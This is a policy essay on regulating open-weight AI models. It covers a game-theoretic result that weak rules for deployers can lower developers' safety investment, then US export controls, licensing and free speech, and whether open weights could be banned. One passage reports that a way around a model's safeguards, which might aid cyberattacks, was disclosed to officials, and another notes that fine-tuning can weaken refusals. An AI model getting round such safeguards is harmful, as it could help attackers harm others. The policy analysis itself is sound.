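With these figures, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe than having no rule. Near the bottom of that range, safety falls by almost a quarter. Below 0.375 the developer does better by contributing as before, and above 0.5 the final safety level can't be lower than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple kind where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak rule for the specialist reduces safety.

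Rules for both companies can leave them better off, as in the last row, because each would invest more if it were sure the other would too. Without a rule, the specialist could promise to invest more and then break the promise once the developer had spent its money.

In a revised version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. They solved an example for 105,651 combinations of minimum levels and again found that some rules backfired and others helped both companies. Rules that applied only to the developer never backfired.

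The result assumes that safety is a single number, that the specialist can replace whatever the developer leaves out, and that nothing the specialist does makes the product less safe. But a clinic can't easily make up for poor safety training, and fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The model also omits lawsuits, reputation and users who intend harm. Laufer says in the Fast Company Middle East article *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law.

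It also fits closed models better than open ones. In this theoretical model, the developer invests in safety because it receives part of the specialist's revenue. If it gives the weights away and earns nothing from the product, it invests nothing in safety, whether or not there is a rule for the specialist. The proof excludes that case. Real open developers invest in safety, so they must have other reasons, such as their reputation or their own paid service.

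The research is therefore a good argument against assuming that a weak rule for deployers is harmless, but it can't show how much developers would cut back in practice. Researchers could study this by comparing how much safety testing developers do before and after a law places duties only on their customers.

### Export controls

In the United States, the debate about open weights has focused on national security. In 2024 NTIA, a government agency, listed the main ways to restrict open weights in *Policy Approaches*, including bans on wide distribution, export controls, licences for companies that receive weights, and official review before release.

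Export controls require a licence to send certain goods or technology to another country or to give them to foreign nationals. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended these controls to the weights of some advanced closed models but, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains, not to models whose weights were public. Chris McGuire, a former official, told ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* in June 2026 that the Trump administration wasn't enforcing the earlier controls on models but had just introduced new ones.

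The new controls led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The Commerce Department had ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable returned on 1 July with more safeguards, while Mythos remained limited to approved American institutions.

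The order called for information that Anthropic didn't have about its users, and Anthropic could obey only because it controlled access. It couldn't have obeyed a similar order about a model whose weights were public. Reddie also doubts that the law clearly covers hosted models. The weights stay in the United States while people abroad use the models over the internet, so it's uncertain what the company has exported.

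Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one plausible chokepoint, because a company needs many advanced chips to train a leading model and a smaller number to run it for customers. Hosting companies are another, because a government can identify a cloud provider that rents out GLM-5.3, but not someone who runs a small model on a laptop.

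A government could also act before publication, since US export rules generally don't cover information that is already public. But this would affect American developers and not Chinese ones, which publish many of the leading open models. Just Security adds that controls on open models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States.

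### Licensing and free speech

The government could instead require developers to get permission before they publish a capable model's weights. This might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission to publish.

Courts haven't decided whether weights count as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models are built from human expression and have a strong claim to count as speech. If courts agreed, the government would have to show a compelling reason for a restriction and that a narrower one wouldn't do.

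In the nearest precedent, a federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that the government couldn't require a mathematician to get an export licence before publishing the source code of his encryption software. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could settle the question. Even if the ruling had stood, Rozenshtein's distinction would still matter, because the ruling concerned code that programmers read.

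*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case weights do turn out to be speech. In a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and prove their case, with prompt review by a court. A short deadline for AI licensing decisions would protect developers from officials who never answer, but it could also make it harder to test a model properly. A regulator that needed four months to study a model's knowledge of biology might have to approve or refuse it after one month.

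Requiring a licence would be easiest to defend for a model that had shown a serious danger in tests and had no equivalent already available. If people could download a similar model from a Chinese developer, an American company could argue that refusing it a licence restricted speech without making anybody safer.

### Could a government ban open weights?

A complete ban on open weights would have to cover more than publication. If the US only stopped American companies from publishing weights, people could still download foreign models. If it also made American hubs remove those models, people could still get them from hubs abroad. A ban on possession would cover the copies already on people's computers, but the government would have to search private devices to enforce it.

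The number of copies makes it even harder to find users. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen models have more than a billion downloads and are the basis for about 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face. Even if only a small share of those downloads came from separate users, there would be too many users to find.

A narrower ban could still have a large effect on businesses. In mid-2026, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text that customers processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosted models. The government could order American hosts to stop offering these models, and most companies would obey. A bank would probably switch to another supplier within weeks, but a criminal could keep using a copy at home.

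Whether a ban on hosting would be worthwhile depends on its purpose. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares free Chinese models with Huawei's telecoms business because both can make customers depend on other products from Chinese companies. A ban could reduce that dependence because it affects legitimate businesses. For the same reason, it would do much less to prevent attacks.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects a ban but argues that open developers, like closed ones, should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This duty would apply before release, when the developer can still change the model. It would bind foreign developers only if they had US business they didn't want to lose, or if their own governments adopted similar rules.
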